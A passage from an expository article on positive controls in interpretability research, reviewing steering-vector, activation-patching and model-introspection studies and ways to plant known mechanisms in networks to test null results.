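| No influence, or a blind measurement | Food placed beside the agent | If food-seeking does not rise, the measurement is blind |
| A missed edit, or too small a dose | The same readout at several strengths | If the estimate stays put at every strength, the edit missed |
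| A missed edit, or a blind measurement | The readout and the nearby food together | Whichever fails to respond shows where the fault lies |
| Too small a dose, or a blind measurement | Food at several distances | If the score responds to small changes in distance, the measurement is not blind |

The nearby food is a positive control because the researchers already know that it attracts the agent. A positive control tests only the parts of the experiment it involves. This one tests the food-seeking score, but not whether anyone can edit the agent's energy.

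### A direction that is bound to work

Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, studied a Gemma model that had to choose 1, 2 or 3 and scored that many points. Some prompts added that choosing 3 would cause pain, and others that choosing 2 would bring pleasure. Without either addition, the model chose 3 in all 50 runs. When the prompt rated the pain on a numerical scale, the model never chose 3 in 498 readable answers.

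To find out how the description affects the choice, Bianco and Shiller subtracted the average activation for pain prompts from the average for pleasure prompts. They added the resulting direction at the last token of the prompt, a little over a third of the way through the network, and measured the log odds of choosing 2 over 3, which were 1.25 before the intervention. As a positive control, they added a direction computed from the network's output weights for the two digits.

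| Direction added | Change at strength +200 | Change at strength −200 |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure minus pain | +0.94 | −1.56 |
| Output weights for "2" minus those for "3" | +49.8 | −59.2 |

Bianco and Shiller call the output direction a sanity check because it favours "2" by construction. Its large effect shows that their code adds vectors correctly and that the log odds can change. But this direction bypasses any representation of pain or pleasure, so its effect cannot show whether the pleasure-minus-pain direction captured what the model uses to decide.

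The control also makes the concept's effect look smaller than it is. Log odds of 1.25 mean that the model gives 2 a probability of 78%, counting only these two digits. The pleasure-minus-pain direction raises this to 90%, and the reversed direction lowers it to 42%, which makes the other digit more likely. A shift of 50 is far larger than necessary to change any decision, so it is a poor standard for judging whether an effect is important.

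The smaller effect may have nothing to do with pain. Bianco and Shiller report no tests of random directions, and a random vector of length 200 might have as large an effect. The pleasure-minus-pain direction had practically no effect at low strengths. Two layers earlier, its effect reversed, with strength +200 lowering the log odds by 0.69.

They also replaced the last token's whole activation with the average for pain or for pleasure, and the log odds stayed at exactly 1.25. The output direction control cannot help interpret this null result, because it involved adding a vector rather than replacing an activation. A suitable positive control would copy the last token's activations from a prompt without pain, where the model chooses 3, into a prompt with pain. Copying them just before the output must make the model answer "3". Repeating this at earlier layers would show where the copy is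 no longer enough to change the answer.

### No vector known to work

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* describes an agent, the language model gpt-oss-20b, that must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a text-based grid world. The agent writes out its reasoning before each move. The researchers interrupted this reasoning, edited the activations at up to 12 of the latest tokens, and made the agent choose a move.

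| Intervention | Agent switched to the intended move |
|---|---|
| Steering vector for a move | 3.6% |
| Random vector of the same length | 3.6% |
| A few directions copied from another run | 0% |
| All activations at those tokens copied from another run | 20.8% |
| A sentence recommending the agent's second choice | 62.5–100% |

The last row shows that the measurement can detect an effect. Adding one sentence to the reasoning switched the move in every case where the agent's confidence in its eventual choice was below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases where it was at least 95%. Adding a neutral sentence changed the move in only 9.6% of cases.

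The recommendation is a much larger intervention than a steering vector because it adds new tokens that every layer processes. Copying all the activations is a more realistic standard. Copying shows that these tokens carry some information that can redirect the agent, but it redirected only about one choice in five, even at the layer where it worked best.

That leaves three possible explanations for the 3.6%. The vector may have missed the representation of the move, it may have been too weak, or the agent may not choose its move from information stored in this form. A vector already known to redirect moves at these tokens would show whether adding a vector there can change the move at all. According to the study, no such positive control is available for this model.

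The study's readout cannot show whether the steering vector changed the represented move from "left" to "right", because it estimates how decided the agent is, not which move it favours. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.77 with the agent's decisiveness, compared with 0.64 for a baseline that used the length of the reasoning, but even a perfect readout of decisiveness would not answer that question. The study rightly does not conclude that the information at these tokens is unused.

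### Can a model tell that someone has edited its activations?

Ferrara's introspection study supports its null result much more strongly. Eight language models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters worked on items from twelve existing benchmarks. Ferrara altered their activations in some runs and asked the models whether anything about their computation had changed. The comparisons included sham runs, random vectors, and an unedited copy of the model that saw only the visible text. The study made more than 78,000 measurements across all its experiments.

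The main score is the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen edited run gets a higher detection score than a randomly chosen sham run, with ties counted as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. For yes-or-no reports, it simplifies to

AUROC = ½ + (hit rate − false-alarm rate)/2.

The largest comparison had 11,216 pairs of edited and sham runs. The models reported a change 0.14 percentage points more often in the edited runs, which gives an AUROC of about 0.5 + 0.0014/2 = 0.5007.

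This tiny difference is statistically significant, but Ferrara tested for equivalence instead and calculated the smallest margin the data support. The advantage over guessing is below 0.15 percentage points of AUROC (p < 0.0001).

Two further checks address the other explanations. To test for a blind measurement, Ferrara fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to report edits, using 400 random directions, and then tested it on 100 new ones. It reported a change in all 100 edited runs and in none of 100 sham runs. Perfect scores would make d′ infinite, but counting half an error in each condition gives

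d′ = Φ⁻¹(0.995) − Φ⁻¹(0.005) ≈ 5.15.

This matches the published figure, which is therefore the highest that 100 runs of each kind allow under that correction.

To test whether the edits left a trace, Ferrara trained linear readouts to distinguish edited from sham runs. At the edited layer, they correctly classified 46 of 48 held-out cases (95.8%) for Qwen2.5-7B and 36 of 48 (75.0%) for Mistral-7B. None of 200 readouts trained on shuffled labels did as well for either model. Readouts at the later layers that Ferrara tested made no errors, so those layers had not undone the edit.

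Ferrara concludes that the information is present but does not reach the models' reports. The evidence supports this well for yes-or-no reports from the two models with readouts, but it has several gaps.

The bound comes from 11,216 pairs, all involving Qwen2.5-7B or Mistral-7B. A separate comparison of all eight models has only 508 pairs, and its estimates of d′ for individual models range from −0.43 to +0.53. These results provide no evidence of detection, but they do not limit it to near 0.15 points in the other six models.

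About two thirds of the pairs come from Qwen2.5-7B. In the comparison of eight models, its readable answers always said that nothing had changed. Answers that never vary give an estimate of zero with a very narrow confidence interval, however much the model registers internally. Its stated confidence did vary, averaging 0.62 after an edit and 0.86 after a sham, and separated the two with an AUROC of 0.647. The stated confidence therefore carried information about the edit that the yes-or-no answer lacked. However, an edited model might be less confident about any question, so this is not yet evidence of introspection. Ferrara also notes that this estimate was the largest of eight and was not corrected for that selection.

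The handling of unreadable answers changes the result by more than the measured effect. The main analysis drops any pair with an unreadable answer. Counting unreadable answers as no evidence of a change moves d′ from 0.004 to −0.122, because edited runs produced more of them. The bound of 0.15 points therefore applies only to pairs in which both answers were readable. In the most extreme case, Qwen3-14B gave readable answers in only 5 of 384 runs, because the 128-token limit cut off its reasoning before it could answer. Ferrara excluded the model for that reason.

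Some untrained models did respond to an edit. GLM-4-9B reported a change in 6.7% of runs after the main edit, 4.5% after a sham and 38% after a random vector. The random vector and the sham differ by a d′ of about 1.4. Ferrara treats such reports as a reaction to disturbance rather than access to the edited state, and the vector may simply have made the word "yes" more likely. The random vector still acts as an unplanned positive control, because it shows that GLM's reports can respond to changes in its activations. The main edit may therefore have been too weak to produce a response.

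Ferrara admits that impact matching succeeded only for Qwen2.5-7B, which makes this last result harder to interpret. GLM's random vector matched the main edit only in length and may have disturbed the model much more. Testing both edits at increasing strengths, and measuring the disturbance each time, would show whether GLM detects the main edit at some higher strength.

The fine-tuned model's result also does not show that the main edit was strong enough for an untrained model to notice. Its test replaced the activations at the first three tokens with a random direction, while the dose tests scaled the existing activations. The result shows only that the scoring can recognise a model that detects one kind of edit perfectly.

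### Silence about injected pain

Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, applies the same approach to the pain vector from the button experiments by Tagliabue and colleagues. The models were Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, with and without the fine-tuning that stops the Qwen models from denying feelings. Each model read a neutral task and wrote an answer with the vector present. It then chose what it had noticed from five options: pain, sadness, fear, a push without emotion, or nothing.

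In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, the rate of naming pain was zero in 35 of 36 combinations of model, wording and strength. In the remaining combination, Llama named pain in 4 of 120 trials. It also named pain in 3 of 120 when it saw the same altered answer without the vector, so it was probably reacting to its own words. Qwen2.5-32B never named the injected pain in 2,880 trials. (Zero in 120 independent trials is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%.)

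The controls cover most of the other explanations:

| Control | Explanation it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Readout at the last token before the report | The vector's effect had faded | Told pain from sadness with 98–100% accuracy |
| Choice between deleting photos and turning on a lamp | The dose was too small to matter | Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photos in 80–83% of trials, against 0% without the vector |
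| Fine-tuned reporter | The measurement was blind | Named the injected state correctly on held-out tasks |
| Unsteered model reading the steered answers | The altered text contained no sign of emotion | Saw pain in 15–79% of answers at the highest strength |
| Random vectors with the same effect on the output, within 3% | The model reacts to any disturbance | Few reports of any change from the three models without extra fine-tuning |

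Fine-tuning the models against denying feelings changed their answers when the question mentioned an injected pattern. After this fine-tuning, the smaller Qwen model reported a push without emotion in 90–96% of trials in every condition, including sham runs, and the larger one did so in 71% of sham runs. Most of those answers were therefore not a response to the vector.

The impact matching is much better here than in the earlier study. But Ferrara ran both studies with the same software, so neither independently confirms the other.

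The fine-tuned reporter is weaker evidence than its perfect score suggests. Ferrara trained another version on six states, including pain and fear, and tested it on five new ones. The Qwen version identified the new states correctly in 0–6% of trials and labeled sadness "pain" every time, while the Llama version identified none. The reporter had apparently learned to attach a label to each training vector instead of describing its state. Ferrara concedes that fine-tuning may create a path from activations to reports rather than reveal one the model already had.

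The reporter in the earlier introspection study generalised to new directions, but its task was easier because it only had to detect that something had changed.

Other emotions provide a more natural positive control. In another set of runs, Ferrara kept the vector active while the model answered the question. Ferrara also had the same steered model judge the tone of a neutral passage written by someone else, to separate self-reports from a general tendency to mention the emotion. At the highest strength, Qwen2.5-7B named fear in 37.2% of reports about itself and 7.5% of judgements about the passage. For pain, the figures were 1.1% and 5.0%. No one had trained this model to report injected states, yet the fear result shows that at least some of its reports can respond to them. A weakness of this control is that most answers at this strength did not follow the required format, so another model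 had to classify them.

It is less clear that the vector produces pain. Ferrara steered Llama with four kinds of vector as it completed sentences ending in "I feel:", and none of the 160 completions mentioned physical pain. With the pain vector at its usual strength, 9 out of 10 completions contained words such as "guilty" or "ashamed". If a model accurately noticed a state of self-reproach, none of the five options would have matched it. The readout and the fine-tuned reporter cannot reveal this problem, because they can succeed by distinguishing the vectors, whatever the vectors represent.

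With the vector active during the question at about its usual strength, Llama answered that nothing had changed in 93.6% of reports, and the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B did so in all of them. A missing option does not explain why they gave this answer so often. The evidence that these models fail to report a change is therefore stronger than the evidence that they fail to recognise pain.

### Easy and difficult positive controls

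Positive controls usually have large effects because researchers choose interventions that are sure to work. To check that a steering vector could pass all the tests in their audit, Luo and colleagues used one meant to make a model continue English text in French. They also tried a harder case, a vector meant to make text less toxic. Each test used 512 items and 999 placebos per family. Every vector had to beat its placebos on both its average effect and its 26th-smallest effect, which represents the items where it worked worst.

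| Model and vector | Average effect | 26th-smallest effect | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, French | 12.5 | 7.17 | Yes |
| DeepSeek, French | 1.23 | 0.53 | Yes |
| Qwen, less toxic | 1.12 | −0.29 | No |
| DeepSeek, less toxic | 2.65 | 0.61 | Yes |

Luo and colleagues had specified these tests in advance, and the French vector passed in both models, so the audit's standard is not impossible to meet. (None of the three passes is robust to a small departure from the assumption that the labels within each pair are interchangeable.)

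The French positive control does not show that the audit would have detected a genuine vector against sycophancy. The French vector worked well in Qwen even on the items where it was weakest. The sycophancy vector had a large average effect, but its effect was in the wrong direction on at least seven of 128 questions. Because the French vector worked almost everywhere, it cannot show how the audit treats a real but uneven effect. The sycophancy audit also used fewer items, fewer placebos and a different method of shuffling labels.

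The toxicity vector resembles the difficult case more closely, but it is not useful as a hard positive control because nobody knows whether it should pass. When it failed in Qwen, the audit may have been too insensitive, or the vector may have had no specific effect.

They can arrange this by building directions with a known amount of the target in them. Let u be the target direction and r a random direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. Then

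a·u + √(1 − a²)·r

also has length 1, and its cosine with the target is exactly a. For the direction (0.6, 0.8), with (0.8, −0.6) as r, a cosine of 0.5 gives about (0.99, −0.12). Reducing a step by step produces a series of increasingly weak positive controls. Luo and colleagues used a series of implanted directions to find out how sensitive their test of the average effect is. They did not do so for the test based on the worst items, which is why they treat the failed sycophancy audit as inconclusive.

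Halving the cosine does not necessarily halve the effect, because the network's response may not be proportional to the vector's component along the target. Researchers should therefore report how much each implanted direction changes the behaviour, as well as its cosine with the target.

### Planting a mechanism

A direction of known alignment tests the statistics, but the test still depends on the network responding. To test the whole experiment, researchers need a network in which they know that the target variable affects behaviour and by how much.

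The energy researchers could give a copy of their agent an extra rule that adds

k × (1 − represented energy)

to the log odds of stepping towards food. They would then repeat the entire experiment on it, including building the vector and choosing its strength. Suppose the copy otherwise ignores energy, the edit lowers represented energy by 0.40, and the agent would step towards food half the time without the edit. The table shows how often the researchers would find a significant effect at the 5% level if their measurement had a standard error of 4 points.

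| Planted strength, k | True rise in food-seeking | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 points | >99% |
| 2 | 19 points | >99% |
| 1 | 10 points | 69% |
| 0.5 | 5 points | 24% |

An easy positive control with k = 4 would succeed almost every time, but the same experiment would miss a 5-point effect three times out of four. A null result in the original agent would therefore be reasonable evidence against an influence as strong as k = 2, but weak evidence against one of k = 0.5. Success rates lower than these would mean that some step before the final measurement, such as building the vector, loses part of the effect.

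Other researchers have built networks around known mechanisms. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) created Tracr, a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Because the compiler assigns each of the program's variables a place in the activations, an experimenter can calculate what an edit should do before running it. A program can also compute a variable and never use it, which provides a known null, since editing that variable should have no effect on the output. If an experiment does find an effect, the edit is changing the output through something other than that variable.

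However, networks compiled with Tracr keep variables separate that a trained network might store in overlapping directions, so a method that works on a compiled network may fail on an ordinary one. InterpBench, a collection by Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), narrows this gap with networks that are trained to follow a known mechanism and have weights more like those of ordinary networks. A person still wrote each mechanism in advance. If a method can't find the mechanisms in these networks, its null results elsewhere deserve little trust. Even a method that finds them could miss an influence that an ordinary policy spreads over many layers, or one that appears only in a few situations.
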